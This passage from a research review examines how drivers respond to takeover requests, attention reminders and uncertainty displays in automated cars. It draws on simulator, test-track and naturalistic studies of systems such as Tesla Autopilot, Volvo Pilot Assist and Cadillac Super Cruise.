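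Isabella Gegoff and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation still helps when the automation is highly reliable. Participants chose vehicles for missions using an aid whose advice was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. A more transparent display made decisions faster and more accurate overall. It stopped people from rejecting too much good advice from the less reliable aid, but not from accepting too much bad advice from the more reliable one. This result favours Bainbridge's position over Norman's.

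### From an hour in a simulator to years at work

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours and contained far more failures than ordinary work does. Even the more reliable constant routine in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues missed a malfunction about every five minutes. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by including only one automation failure in a 30-minute session, though half an hour is still very short compared with months of uneventful driving. Participants were more likely to miss the failure when they had other tasks to do, and when it came late in the session.

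Participants also knew that researchers were watching them. In Sarter and Woods's 1994 study, an observer sat behind the pilots and an instructor beside them. Being watched probably makes people monitor more carefully, so experiments may well underestimate complacency. Observation should have less effect on gaps in knowledge, since a pilot who doesn't know what a mode does cannot fix that by trying harder. On the other hand, students with nothing at stake may ignore an alarm that a nurse or controller would investigate.

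The error rates do not carry over to ordinary flights either, because Sarter and Woods filled an hour with situations that a pilot may rarely meet, and the instructor did not step in as a colleague might. Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel, with problems appearing readily in full-mission simulators, occasionally in airline service and rarely in accidents. They attribute much of the narrowing to pilots' expertise and the workarounds that airlines teach.

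## Driving-simulator and test-track experiments

In most driving experiments on automation messages, a person rides in a simulated or real car that drives itself, often with a game or phone to keep them busy, until the researchers make something go wrong. The researchers vary the message and measure how soon and how well the driver acts. Simulators can stage the same crash for everyone without danger. Test tracks add the movement of a real car, though the obstacles are soft and a researcher usually rides along.

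### How much warning drivers need

Research on takeover requests still builds on *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), a simulator experiment. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless they received a takeover request. They also gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved and revealed a crash in their lane, and a tone and an icon signaled the drivers to take over. Half the drivers received this request 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half received it 7 seconds before. Another group drove the route by hand, without a warning tone.

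Drivers given 5 seconds of warning first braked after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds braked after 3.1. The 7-second group therefore used about one of its two extra seconds before braking and had the other for the manoeuvre. In the 5-second group, three drivers stopped needlessly or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Peak acceleration, a measure of how hard drivers braked or steered, averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds of warning and 5.7 with 7, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 respectively for people driving by hand. Most drivers in each automated group did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

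This experiment gives stronger evidence that drivers in both the 5- and 7-second warning groups handled the car worse than people who had been driving all along. Researchers often cite it for the finding that a shorter warning makes drivers react faster but more clumsily. With 28 drivers left in the analysis, the difference in peak acceleration between the two warning groups was not statistically significant.

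Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds and individual study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that simulators and real cars differ, but the gap may come from the drivers, because manufacturers generally use trained test drivers who are watching the road.

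The review also lists 11 experiments, whose recommended warning times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest warning tested. Those experiments can show that 4 or 5 seconds is too short, but not how long is too long. Liang and colleagues propose that longer warnings improve takeovers up to a point and then make them worse, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. There is much more evidence for the improvement than for the decline. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good result. Wan and Wu (2018) tried warnings of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover, while Yin and Pan (2020) found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

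The quality of a takeover is harder to measure than its speed. A driver who slams on the brakes stays well clear of the obstacle and would score well on a measure based on the margin before a collision, even though the car behind might hit them.

### Requests that come in stages

In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) tested a request to take manual control that became more urgent in stages. They ran the test on a track for the US road-safety regulator, and 25 people rode in a Lexus prototype that simulated Level 3. The staged request began with a tone, a message to prepare for manual control and a countdown. After 20 seconds, a voice asked the driver to turn the automation off. An orange warning followed ten seconds later, and a red warning with braking came ten seconds after that.

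Drivers took an average of 17.0 seconds to take over after the staged request began, compared with 2.3 seconds when the car went straight to the red warning. All of them took over before the staged request reached its third stage. They had seen a video of all four stages beforehand, and most seem to have used the time the countdown gave them. The 17 seconds therefore reflect the message more than how fast the drivers could respond. When the red warning came on and there was a box on the road 10 seconds ahead, they took over in 2.1 seconds.

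A similar effect may explain the wide range in another simulator experiment. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Some of the slow drivers may have needed that long, while others may have been in no hurry. A designer who uses such data to set a warning time has to know which drivers needed the time. The average would not help, because in most studies a few drivers take far longer than the rest.

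Blanco and colleagues also saw a drawback to alerts that start gently. Some drivers put their other task first and seemed to feel obliged to finish it before responding. The delay does little harm before a planned motorway exit, which the car can signal miles ahead, but it would be dangerous if the lane markings were already fading.

### Sight, sound and touch

In one experiment, 25 people in a Level 2 Chevrolet prototype did tasks such as writing emails until an alert signaled them to take control. They took an average of 4.8 seconds to do so when the alert was a light alone, and 1.3 seconds when the seat also vibrated. Drivers took 2.9 seconds to respond to a red light and 6.3 seconds to respond to a yellow one, which some missed altogether. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* explains that a visual signal works less well when the driver's other task also occupies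 the eyes.

The differences were much smaller in a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which compared every combination of the three senses. Liang and colleagues give the average takeover times, in seconds:

| Request uses | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Touch | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Sight and touch | 2.15 | 1.88 |
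| Touch and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Sight and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Drivers responded faster to requests that used two senses than to those that used one, but adding a third did not consistently speed them up further. The largest difference was about half a second, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 15 metres. This was smaller than the variation between drivers, whose response times had a standard deviation of about a second within each condition. The best reason to add sound or vibration is probably that fewer drivers miss the request, which average response times do not capture well.

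Traffic can affect takeover time more than the driver's other task does. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Azimi and colleagues similarly found that the type of hazard had a larger effect than conversation or a memory task. Conversation and memory tasks leave the eyes free, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of reading or typing.

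Urgent signals can also slow drivers' responses. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers responded quickly to urgent requests on straight roads, but on curves they responded more slowly to urgent requests than to non-urgent ones. Perhaps drivers in a bend need to work out where the road goes before they can steer.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*, tested adding a peppermint scent to an auditory takeover reminder. After 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, participants heard a beep, either alone or with the scent, which an experimenter released by hand at the time of the beep or 3 seconds before it. Drivers later reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials when it was released with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when it was released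 earlier. The results can't show whether peppermint helps, because technical faults left 33 usable trials out of a planned 54 and each condition used a different traffic scenario. Scent is also hard to time because it takes a few seconds to reach the driver, and the researchers did not measure when it arrived.

### Adjusting the warning to the driver

Because takeover times vary so much, Liang and colleagues want the car to predict how long this driver will need in this situation and then add a buffer:

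warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer

The published recommendations give an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. Together, these amount to 288 metres of travel at 120 km/h. A car can give that much warning of roadworks marked on its map, but not of an obstacle that its sensors detect at 150 metres. The 6-second figure is also weak because most of the recommendations behind it were just the longest warning tested.

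Gomaa and colleagues looked for rules that a car could use to adapt its takeover requests to the situation. In one simulator study, 37 people received requests 4, 8 or 12 seconds in advance. In another, 29 people received them either in their line of sight or on a tablet beside the wheel. The researchers suggest longer warnings in the line of sight for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter warnings on the tablet for hazards in simple surroundings. These proposals are based on tests of fixed settings. The obvious next experiment would compare a car that follows the rules with one that always gives the same warning time, such as 10 seconds.

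### Reminders to watch the road

Blanco and colleagues tested attention reminders. Fifty-six people spent three one-hour sessions in a Level 2 Cadillac prototype, with tasks to do on a tablet. One group got a reminder after looking away for 2 seconds, another after 7, and a third got none. Each reminder began as a light, with seat vibration added after 5 seconds and a sound after 10.

Drivers who received the 2-second reminders watched the road most over the whole experiment, even though those reminders produced no detectable rise in attention to it. The reminders came before attention had fallen far, so there was little to restore. The 7-second reminders did produce a clear rise, so judging the reminders only by what drivers did just afterwards would have wrongly favored the 7-second ones.

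Drivers took 2.4 seconds to respond to reminders in the first hour and 3.0 in the second and third. Some ignored the light and waited for the seat to vibrate. The slower responses are consistent with habituation, since nothing was wrong with the car when the reminders came.

The experimenters also made the car drift out of its lane. Without an alert, 23 of 49 drivers didn't take control until the experimenter told them to. With a light and a vibrating seat, the figure was 1 of 54.

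Drivers who ignored one of these reminders only got a stronger one. Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, tested a prototype with 25 drivers and found that they complied substantially more when ignoring alerts had consequences, such as having to put their hands back on the wheel. According to Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, drivers under that rule also dealt better with a lane drift that came without an alert. An independent repeat would be useful because the prototype was close to a design intended for production and Green had worked on such systems at General Motors.

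Designers often start with a silent light because they worry that sounds and vibrations will annoy customers. In 2013, Ioannis Politis, Stephen Brewster and Frank Pollick tested warnings in a driving simulator, using every combination of sight, sound and touch at three levels of urgency. Warnings that used more senses got quicker responses. Participants also rated them as more urgent and more annoying, but the effect on annoyance was smaller than the effect on urgency. However, the participants were steering the simulated car themselves and experienced the warnings only in a short session. Drivers might tolerate a sound for an hour but not on every commute.

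### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

All these reminders aim to get drivers to look at the road or hold the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested whether that is enough, using three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues later analysed second-by-second data from the 76 drivers in two of the experiments.

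The car was a 2016 Volvo XC90. A safety driver in the back seat helped simulate automation that seemed to steer and control speed almost perfectly, so the results do not describe a Volvo product. Before the drive, the experimenters told drivers that they had to supervise at all times and that the system could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 drivers had classroom training on this. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a text reminder, then stronger ones that could include a sound. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got reminders if they let go.

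The drivers followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h without trouble. Then, as they came over a crest, they could see an inflatable car or a garbage bag in their lane about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front soon hid the object again, then swerved away when the object was 60 metres, or 3 seconds, ahead. The automation did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Only one of the 76 looked away during the last two seconds. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

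Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel hit the object, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. With so few drivers, the requirement's true effect could be anything from a crash rate about 17 percentage points lower to one 25 points higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that holding the wheel is not enough to prevent crashes, but only weak evidence that it makes no difference. Pipkorn and colleagues note that holding the wheel might help more when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver could resist by reflex.

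Drivers' expectations of the car mattered more. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that it would handle the object, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so those who had just hit the garbage bag may well have reported high trust to explain why. But other evidence also suggests that expectations mattered. In a follow-up analysis, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, despite what the experimenters had told them. High-trust drivers also steered later, typically 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to distances of 21 and 37 metres.

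Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how quickly an object grows in the driver's view as the car approaches it. Someone driving by hand brakes or steers when the object grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake accepts more of that growth before acting, and by the time it is clear that the car will not respond, there may be no room left to avoid the object.

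A reminder such as "Keep eyes on road" can't correct that expectation, because it directs drivers' gaze without informing them that they are responsible for braking. A driver monitoring system that measured attention by gaze would have classified nearly every driver who crashed as attentive until impact. It might even strengthen the wrong belief, if drivers conclude that they only have to look at the road.

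Gaze earlier in the drive was still informative, since about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Slow responses to reminders were also associated with crashing, so a car could treat a record of slow responses as a warning sign even when the driver is looking ahead. Because all 76 drivers were subject to the reminders, the experiment can't show how many more would have crashed without them.

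The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers in hands-off Level 2 responded to hazards later and came closer to a collision than people driving manually, although there was no consistent difference in how soon they first looked at the hazard.

An alarm might have prompted the drivers in the Volvo to act sooner, but a system can only warn of an object it detects, and this one supposedly could not detect the object. Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has an active role. Their briefing did not make that role unmistakable, even though it was more thorough than what most car buyers get.

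### Showing what the car is unsure of

A status display could correct drivers' expectations during the drive. Johannes Beller, Matthias Heesen and Mark Vollrath (2013) tested a symbol that signalled automation uncertainty in a simulated car. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time before a collision. They also trusted the automation more and seemed to know more about the situation and the automation's fallibility.

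Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 Swedish drivers ride in a simulated car through snow and showed one group a continuous display of how well the car could cope. On average, that group took control faster when necessary than the drivers without the display. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road.

In 2019, Alexander Kunze and colleagues showed drivers the automation's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while they did a visual search task. The drivers watched more closely when uncertainty was high and took over more safely, but their workload rose and they did worse at the search task.

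Takeovers improved in all three experiments, while trust rose in one and fell in another. Average trust is a poor test of such a display, because a good one should raise trust on a clear road and lower it in snow. The displays also changed when people looked at the road. Drivers in Helldin's experiment could safely look away more because the display signaled when to look back, which suits Level 3 automation but would be disengagement in a Level 2 car.

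Vibration can serve a similar purpose without occupying the eyes. In a simulator experiment for the thesis *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), participants played Fruit Ninja while a Level 4 car drove, and some felt vibration patterns that stood for different road and traffic situations. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly and looked up less often than the others, and their game scores were no lower. The drivers in the Volvo, by contrast, looked at an obstacle without realising that they had to act. Pandey's participants watched recorded drives, though, so the experiment does not show that they could have taken over any better.

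Uncertainty displays can show only the uncertainty that the system can estimate. If a car's sensors do not register a stationary object, the system's confidence estimate may stay high until impact. An uncertainty display would have helped in the Volvo experiment only if the system had detected that the vehicle in front was blocking its sensors' view of the road ahead.

### From one afternoon to months of driving

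As in the flight simulators, events that require a response come far more often in these experiments than in ordinary use. Eriksson and Stanton requested a takeover every 30 to 45 seconds, and drivers in the first experiment by Blanco and colleagues got 18 alerts in 90 minutes. The owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks without an urgent request and then have to remember what the sound means, so drivers probably respond faster in the experiments than they would in ordinary use. The danger is also not real, most obviously in studies that use recorded video, such as *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, whose participants had no vehicle to control.

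The crash rate in the Volvo experiment could be too high or too low as a guide to ordinary driving. Half an hour of near-perfect automation convinced many drivers that the car would stop, and six months might convince more of them. But owners of real Level 2 cars also see them drift, brake for no reason and lose the lane markings, which could teach them what classroom instruction did not. A simulator session is too short to show which kind of experience has more effect, or whether the slower responses to reminders that Blanco and colleagues saw within three hours would level off or get worse. Participants also have to accept the experimenter's choice of reminders, while an owner who finds them annoying can stop using the system or hang a weight on the wheel.

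## Drivers observed in ordinary use

A naturalistic driving study records people in everyday traffic for weeks or months, usually with cameras facing the driver and the road and a device that logs data from the car. Many of the best-known studies of partial automation use data from one programme at MIT, which lends instrumented cars to volunteers around Boston for a month and has also put cameras in owners' Teslas. Because these studies share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies.

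### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues used MIT footage to study how drivers' responses to attention reminders change with experience. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation, 12 of them men, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month after an hour and a half of training. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

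The reminders appeared on the central touchscreen, the car's only display, when the wheel sensor had detected no turning force for a while. They could escalate through four stages:

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, text asking for a slight turning force, flashing blue light | None | None |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster | One short burst | None |
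| 3 | Light flashes faster still | Two short bursts | None |
| 4 | Large red icon and a message that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous | Car slows down, lockout until the end of the trip |

Stage 1 could last about 15 seconds and stage 2 about 10, but the timing varied. Three sequences jumped from stage 1 straight to the lockout. Drivers could end a sequence by nudging the steering wheel, turning a scroll wheel on it or pressing a stalk. They nudged the steering wheel in two-thirds of cases, occasionally with a knee.

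About 98% of the reminders ended at stage 1, after an average of three seconds. The pattern changed during the month:

| Week | Stage 1 only, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, stage 1 reminders rose by 26% per mile and escalated ones fell by 64%. Only 72 sequences escalated in the study, so the true fall could be anywhere from 23% to 83%, but it probably reflects a real improvement. An escalated sequence lasted 18 seconds on average, and by the end of the month drivers rarely let a reminder escalate.

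### Why fewer escalations did not mean more attention

Nudging the wheel ended the sequence of reminders whether or not the driver looked at the road. In the seconds around stage 1 reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Drivers also let go about a second sooner after a reminder ended, and the share of time they spent on non-driving activities, such as eating or holding a phone, rose by 9 percentage points.

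Reminders rose 26% between the first and fourth weeks, but reminders to drivers whose hands were off the wheel appear to have more than tripled, from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. Reminders to drivers who were already touching the wheel appear to have fallen from about 210 to 142. These estimates combine the rates in the table with the share of reminders that began while the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. That share fell from 80% to 43%.

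Drivers spent about as much time with a reminder on the screen in the fourth week (about 17 minutes per 1,000 miles) as in the first (about 16). These figures are the estimated rates of reminders multiplied by their estimated durations.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how the sequence worked and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities. They cite *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles* (Atwood, Guo and Blanco, 2019) for the finding that people can develop an internal timer for when reminders will start, even after fairly brief exposure. But drivers who relied only on such a timer would have nudged the wheel before the icon appeared, making stage 1 reminders rarer. The increase in these reminders suggests that many drivers learned that stage 1 was harmless and used the icon as their cue to nudge.

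The evidence about gaze is less clear. Around stage 1 reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders in the fourth week than in the first, but 8 points less looking at the touchscreen, so their share of time looking at the road probably changed little.

The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a stage 1 reminder and 56% during it, while their time looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. Even an attentive driver with a hand on the wheel could get a reminder if the hand was still, and then had to look away from the traffic to read an instruction to turn the wheel slightly.

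In both the first and fourth weeks, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back after a reminder. But in the test-track experiment by Blanco and colleagues, responses to reminders slowed within three hours. One possible reason for the difference is that ignoring Autopilot's reminders eventually led to a lockout, while ignoring those on the track only produced a stronger signal.

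Four of the 14 drivers had a total of 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three of the four tried to turn Autopilot back on, in two cases within 2 seconds. Mueller and colleagues see lockouts as a useful deterrent for people prone to misuse. But in eight of the nine lockout sequences where hands were visible at the start, the driver was already touching the wheel. Some drivers may have thought they were doing what the icon showed, although the written instruction beside it was to apply a turning force.

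Gaze data were missing for about a third of the stage 1 reminders, 42 of the 72 escalated ones and 11 of the 16 lockouts, mostly because of darkness and sunglasses. The drivers were getting used to the car as well as to Autopilot. No comparison group drove without reminders, so the study can't show how much more drivers would have disengaged without them.

Tesla has since added camera monitoring, and a recall update added more warnings. But the US regulator found that some of the recall's changes were optional and reversible, according to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*.

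### A Volvo that changed during the study

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people who each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, also used wheel torque to check for hands. Dealers updated the software twice during routine servicing, without the researchers asking. After the first update, in June 2017, Pilot Assist kept steering in more places, such as past exits without lane lines. The second, in July 2018, added a picture of hands on a wheel to the reminder and made it change from amber to red as its tones grew more urgent.

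The researchers therefore split the drivers into three groups by the software they had used. They measured how much of their motorway driving time the drivers spent on tasks that take the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, handling a phone or using the car's controls.

| Group | Pilot Assist use, all four weeks | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
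|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update | 2.6 hours | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After the first | 3.0 hours | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both | 25.9 hours | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in the two earlier groups did these tasks less when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but later they did them more when using Pilot Assist. Reagan and colleagues suggest that the drivers grew to trust the system. Drivers in the last group did these tasks from the start, for almost a third of the time they used Pilot Assist.

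The figures for the earlier groups are based on very little driving. After the first update, ten people used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so the 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction. In the group that drove before either update, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the second fortnight was not statistically significant for these tasks as a whole. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises the study as showing more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups, but leaves out the first fortnight for two of them.

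Reagan and colleagues could not attribute the last group's greater distraction to the software updates, because the groups differed in other ways that could have affected drivers' behaviour. The researchers had changed the recruitment rules to favour people who drove a lot on motorways, and the last group spent more than twice as many hours on them as either of the others. The last group's training emphasised the benefits of Pilot Assist, whereas the earlier groups' training had emphasised its limits. The groups also drove in different years, while Massachusetts was debating a ban on handheld phones. To isolate an update's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign the old and new versions to similar drivers during the same months.

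Drivers who had not yet received either update took both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the second two. Automated steering may be part of the reason drivers let go, since IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier analysis in which drivers using only adaptive cruise control were no more likely to take their hands off the wheel than when driving manually.

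### Where drivers look when the car steers

Other studies have measured gaze directly. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gaspar and Carney (2019) found longer single glances away from the road with partial automation on, and an increase in the longest total time with eyes off the road. In a Virginia study of Level 2 cars, drivers spent less time looking at things related to driving when the automation was on.

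In 2021 Alberto Morando and colleagues studied where Tesla drivers looked before and after switching off Autopilot. Drivers were more distracted with it on, according to the Cars.com article *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. This comparison probably exaggerates Autopilot's effect. Drivers often take over because something ahead needs their attention, so they would look at the road more afterwards even if Autopilot had not affected them.

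Drivers also choose when to look away. The 2021 review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* cites many studies in which drivers using automation looked away from the road more, but several in which they were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse. An average over a whole trip can't show whether drivers looked away on an empty straight road or while approaching a line of traffic.

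### Hands-free cars with a camera

Cadillac's Super Cruise was one of the first systems to monitor drivers with a camera, which tracked head direction. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer lent 2018 Cadillac CT6s to 14 people for a month each. Over 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, the system initiated 265 disengagements, about one every 21 miles. The researchers analysed the 187 in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds.

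Drivers had both hands off the wheel more than 75% of the time Super Cruise was on. In the five seconds before a switch-off, 83% of their glances were at the road, so drivers can take their hands off the wheel and still watch the road. But the study did not compare Super Cruise with a car that checks for hands on the wheel, so it can't show whether the camera kept drivers looking ahead.

In the five seconds after a switch-off, the share of glances at the road fell to 68%, and the share at the instrument panel rose from 8% to 27%. Drivers also looked back and forth more often, and their longer looks at the road became much shorter. Gershon and colleagues think the drivers were probably trying to find out why the switch-off had happened or what the current mode was.

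Drivers had good reason to check the mode, because in 89% of cases only the steering stopped and adaptive cruise control kept running, as in the hypothetical car whose lane markings disappeared. A spoken message such as "Steer now, speed control is still on" might have spared drivers some of this checking when they had to steer, but the study did not test one.

Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to take over, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. General Motors has since added automatic lane changes to Super Cruise, so these results describe an early version.

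Camera monitoring can also teach drivers to do the minimum. In *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, 2026), Gershon describes "check behaviors", such as looking at the road just long enough to avoid an alert or briefly touching the wheel. According to the NTSB, the driver in the San Antonio crash looked at the road three times in the last five seconds before impact, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and each look reset the alert timer. The monitoring system classed the driver as attentive. The driver was searching for navigation information and may not have been thinking about the timer.

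A month-long study like that of Mueller and colleagues, but in a car that monitors the driver by camera, could show whether drivers learn to time these looks. If they did, their glances at the road would become shorter and more regular over the weeks, with most lasting just longer than needed to reset the alert.

### Did Autopilot drivers stay vigilant?

Lex Fridman and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They examined whether drivers showed "functional vigilance", the ability to detect important events and judge when to drive themselves and when to supervise. The Tesla drivers they studied used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. Annotators reviewed 18,928 Autopilot switch-offs, found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them and judged whether the driver had anticipated each one or responded in time.

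According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the news site Slashdot, drivers acted before the situation developed in 90.6% of cases and responded promptly in 4.5%. The annotators classed the remaining 4.9% as "other" and found no slow or missed responses. Fridman and colleagues concluded that drivers did not appear to trust Autopilot so much that their functional vigilance suffered significantly.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the sample included only events in which Autopilot switched off. If a driver missed a stopped car and Autopilot braked for it without switching off, the event would not be in the sample. The study could therefore show that drivers who took over usually did so in good time, but not how often drivers failed to take over when they should have.

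Finding no misses is also weak evidence that rare ones don't occur. Rei gives a total of 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot. Even if the sample had captured every miss, a count of zero would be statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one miss in every 37,500 Autopilot miles. At that rate, a fleet would have more than 26,000 misses in a billion Autopilot miles.

The journalist Edward Niedermeyer raises other objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*. MIT screened the drivers who borrowed its cars and gave them more training than most buyers get. It recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts and shareholders might want to make Autopilot look safe. Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this affected his view of the work, but his sampling objections do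 not depend on his opinion of Fridman.

Fridman and colleagues suggested that drivers may have stayed vigilant because they had learned Autopilot's limits from its imperfections. If so, drivers might watch less carefully as the software improves. This would also help explain why so many drivers in Volvo's test-track experiment hit an obstacle after half an hour of near-perfect automation.

More recent evidence supports part of the reassuring account. *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026) describes an analysis of MIT data by Bridge Zhao and Gershon, who found measurable changes in drivers' behaviour, the car's motion and the surroundings several seconds before control passed between driver and car. Drivers therefore do not usually take over without warning. A car that detected these changes might be able to withhold needless reminders, although Wu does not report a test of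 this.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected records of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The data came from openpilot, open-source software that can log a car's own driver assistance or control the car itself. They closely reviewed 6,206 takeovers that happened during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off. Because braking or steering often switches the automation off, this is not strong evidence of anticipation.

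In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (how soon the cars would meet at their current speeds) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A driver can therefore take over in time to avoid a crash and still have a smaller safety margin than before. The recordings show only the road, so they can't show whether drivers who braked late had been looking away.

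The reassuring and worrying findings are compatible, because drivers may look away during easy stretches and still handle nearly every difficulty they see coming. The remaining danger comes from hazards that appear while drivers are looking away, or that they see but expect the car to handle. Such cases are too rare for a study of this size to measure reliably.

### Steering together with the car

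A hands-on reminder comes only after the car has failed to detect the driver's hands. Shared steering, also called cooperative steering, gives drivers a reason to keep hold of the wheel, because they can make small corrections within the lane while the car keeps steering. If any correction switches the automated steering off, drivers learn to leave the wheel alone. Autopilot drivers had to turn the wheel enough for the sensor to detect their hands, but not so much that lane centring stopped.

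In an IIHS survey, owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would drive hands-free in situations most people find unnerving. But what owners say they would do may differ from what they do on the road.

In the Volvo study, the company told Reagan and colleagues that the updates had also increased how much drivers could steer before lane centring stopped. Drivers who had both updates kept both hands off the wheel for an average of about 4 seconds at a time. Before either update, the average was 5.4 seconds in the first fortnight and 11.1 in the second. Volvo's representatives said that the shorter spells fitted the aims of the new design. However, the second update had also made the reminders more noticeable, so the study cannot separate the effects of shared steering, the reminders and the differences between the groups.

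Shared steering may have kept drivers' hands on the wheel, but it did not stop them from doing other tasks. While using Pilot Assist, the drivers with both updates had both hands off the wheel for no more than 2% of the time, but they spent about a third of the time eating, handling phones, using the car's controls or doing similar tasks. Reagan and colleagues suggest combining shared steering with reminders that respond to both the eyes and the hands.

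## Alarm records from hospitals, control rooms and train cabs

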